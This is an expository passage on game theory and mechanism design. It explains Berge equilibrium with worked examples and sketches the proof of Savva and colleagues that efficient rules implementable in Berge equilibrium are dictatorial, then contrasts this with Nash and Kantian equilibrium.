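Altruism might seem to make a designer's job easier. Savva and colleagues test this idea with a concept that the mathematician Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In a Berge equilibrium, each agent's opponents jointly do the best they can for that agent, taking the agent's own message as given. Messages m form a Berge equilibrium in state θ if, for every agent i and every combination of messages m′₋ᵢ from the others,

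uᵢ(h(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(mᵢ, m′₋ᵢ), θ).

This definition works well in Aumann's game of cooperation and caution, where mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium in pure strategies. Mutual caution isn't one, because either player could raise the other's payoff from 7 to 8 by cooperating.

However, a Berge equilibrium may not exist when interests conflict. In the majority mechanism with three consumers, any two can determine which fuel the third gets. A combination of reports is therefore a Berge equilibrium only if all three get the fuel they prefer. If Alice wants gas and Bob wants oil, no Berge equilibrium exists.

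To make an outcome a Berge equilibrium outcome in such cases, the designer must ensure that each agent's own message prevents the others from giving that agent anything better. These restrictions can contradict each other when agents send messages from different equilibria.

In the earlier king-maker example, the rule accepts outcomes a and b, but agent 1 ranks b last and agent 3 ranks a last. Suppose agent 1 sends their message from the equilibrium that yields b, and agent 3 sends theirs from the one that yields a. Agent 1's message rules out every outcome agent 1 prefers to b, which leaves only b. Agent 3's message likewise leaves only a. The outcome cannot be both, so no mechanism implements the rule in Berge equilibrium, although a simple one does so in Nash equilibrium.

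Under Nash equilibrium, a third agent lets the designer identify a single dissenter. But a Berge equilibrium has to withstand changes by everyone except one agent. If two reports match and the third differs, the designer can't tell whether one agent has changed their message or two have.

Savva and colleagues prove that if agents may have any strict ranking, every weakly Pareto-optimal rule that is implementable in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, however many agents there are. The proof takes four steps:

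1. Suppose there is no dictator. For each agent i, there is then a state θᵢ in which the rule accepts an outcome xᵢ that isn't i's favourite.
2. Let each agent i send their message from the equilibrium that yields xᵢ in θᵢ, and call the result w. In θᵢ, agent i likes w no better than xᵢ.
3. Consider a new state in which each agent i ranks everything they preferred to xᵢ first, then w, then the rest. The same messages are a Berge equilibrium there, so the rule accepts w. If some outcome had been better than xᵢ for every agent i, everyone would now prefer it to w, and w wouldn't be efficient. No such outcome can exist.
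4. With three agents, suppose agent 1 preferred a to x₁, agent 2 preferred b to x₂, and agent 3 preferred c to x₃. Take a state in which these three outcomes are above all others and the agents rank them c, b, a; a, c, b; and b, a, c. Efficiency requires the rule to accept one of them, say a. Agents 1 and 3 prefer b to a in this state, and agent 2 preferred b to x₂. So b is better for all three than outcomes the rule accepts, which step 3 ruled out. The other cases are similar.

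Savva and colleagues also show that every rule implementable in Berge equilibrium is implementable in Nash equilibrium. With three or more agents, some rules implementable in Nash equilibrium are not implementable in Berge equilibrium, a loss they call an "altruism tax". With two agents there is no loss, because a Berge equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent chooses the other's message.

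Some rules are still implementable in Berge equilibrium if preferences are restricted. For example, suppose people form couples and everyone regards staying single as the worst outcome. The rule that accepts all stable matchings is then implementable, because leaving everyone single respects every agent's limit.

This notion of altruism is unusual, so the theorem has little bearing on ordinary kindness. In a Berge equilibrium, each agent belongs to a different group of helpers for every other agent, and all these groups must succeed at once. Agents don't weigh one person's gain against another's loss. People who simply care about others' welfare rank outcomes differently from selfish people, but the standard theory of Nash implementation still applies to those rankings.

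Other forms of cooperation also give better results. Savva and colleagues cite John Roemer's work on Kantian equilibrium, in which each agent considers what would happen if everyone changed their action in the same proportion. Roemer showed in 2010 that an efficient, non-dictatorial way of dividing output can be implemented in production economies when agents behave this way. Nobody has yet worked out which rules can be implemented this way when agents may rank the outcomes in any order.
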